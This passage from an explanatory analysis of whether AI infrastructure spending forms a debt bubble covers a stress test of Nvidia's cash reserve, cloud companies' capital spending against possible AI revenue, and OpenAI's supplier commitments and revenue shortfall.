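| Running costs | −36.8 | −36.8 | −36.8 |
| Interest on all bonds | −1.4 | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| Unwanted capacity and AI clouds' rent | −9.5 | −9.5 | −9.5 |
| Ohio guarantee | 0 | 0 | −42.0 |
| Change in reserve | +25.5 | −41.2 | −83.2 |
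| Left from July's reserve of $56.6 billion | 82.1 | 15.4 | −26.6 |

If Nvidia's revenue halved, the company would get through without drawing on its reserve. If revenue fell by two-thirds, the company would use most of the reserve, and if OpenAI also failed, it would need another $27 billion. Interest is the smallest payment in every column.

The June bonds make Nvidia safer in this test. Without them, its July reserve would have been $31.7 billion, and a two-thirds fall in revenue would have left it about $8 billion short. Nvidia already has the money and doesn't have to repay any of it before June 2028.

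The payments to suppliers matter most and are the least certain, because Nvidia hasn't published how much it could cancel. Cutting the $190 billion by a quarter would save $47.5 billion, more than the entire cash loss in the middle column. But some customers would probably fail to pay their bills in such a slump, and the test leaves out most of Nvidia's data centre rent.

Nvidia could also sell more bonds, though it would have to borrow when lenders were most worried about AI. Its high credit rating and tiny interest bill would help, but lenders would also consider its supply commitments.

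### Whether AI revenue can pay for the data centres

The large cloud companies can repay their bonds even if AI disappoints. But Goldman Sachs estimated that their capital spending would take 100% of their cash from operations in 2026. That cash is counted after interest payments, so none would be left to repay debt. BIS economists use a similar measure in their model, subtracting capital spending and debt payments from revenue, and find that the AI industry as a whole could make a loss if the technology disappoints.

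But the cloud companies are choosing to spend that much. Halving their capital spending would free about $385 billion a year, enough to repay the $800 billion of debt in the IMF's figures in a little over two years, although the IMF counts a somewhat different group of companies. Their bonds therefore don't fit the definition of a debt bubble. The cloud companies could safely make such a cut, but it would badly hurt Nvidia, the AI clouds and the builders of data centres, whose revenue depends on that spending.

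It is easier to estimate how much AI would have to earn than how much it earns now. If companies paid 5% interest on $770 billion and had to recover the money over seven years, they would need about $133 billion a year after running costs, or $283 billion a year if they had to recover it over three. These figures overstate the need by counting all capital spending as AI spending, but they cover only one year of construction. Another year at the same pace would add the same amount.

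Customers will pay that much only if AI is worth more to them. The BIS annual report cites studies in which AI saved workers 20% to 50% of their time on particular tasks, but most estimates of the gain for the whole economy are below 1% a year. US output is roughly $30 trillion, so an extra half a percentage point of growth would add about $150 billion to yearly output, and about as much again each following year. That is only slightly more than each year's construction would need from customers if what is built lasts seven years, and AI companies can't keep the whole gain for themselves. They would need larger gains, a lot of foreign customers or slower construction.

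Nvidia reported that its data centre revenue more than doubled in a year, to $107.6 billion in the October quarter. That shows how much its customers are spending on AI, not how much they earn from it, so it doesn't settle whether there is a debt bubble. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that circular financing makes the underlying demand hard to gauge, and the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes uncertainty about how much of the investment will turn into earnings.

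OpenAI is the clearest example of a company that needs very fast growth. It has promised suppliers about $1.15 trillion over the next decade, or $115 billion a year on average. Its $300 billion commitment to Oracle is consistent with other estimates, but the total is less certain. *The economics of the AI boom*, an essay by vikrambahure on a personal website, cites a projection that OpenAI would lose about $14 billion in 2026. OpenAI has also raised more than $170 billion by selling shares, much of it to its own suppliers, including $30 billion to Nvidia.

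Reports in early December that OpenAI had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20% are worrying for its lenders and landlords, but they don't show that its revenue is falling. A company that planned to triple its revenue and missed that goal by 20% would still have grown by 140%. That would be an excellent year for a company with modest debts, but OpenAI's suppliers and landlords have borrowed and built on the assumption that it will grow even faster.
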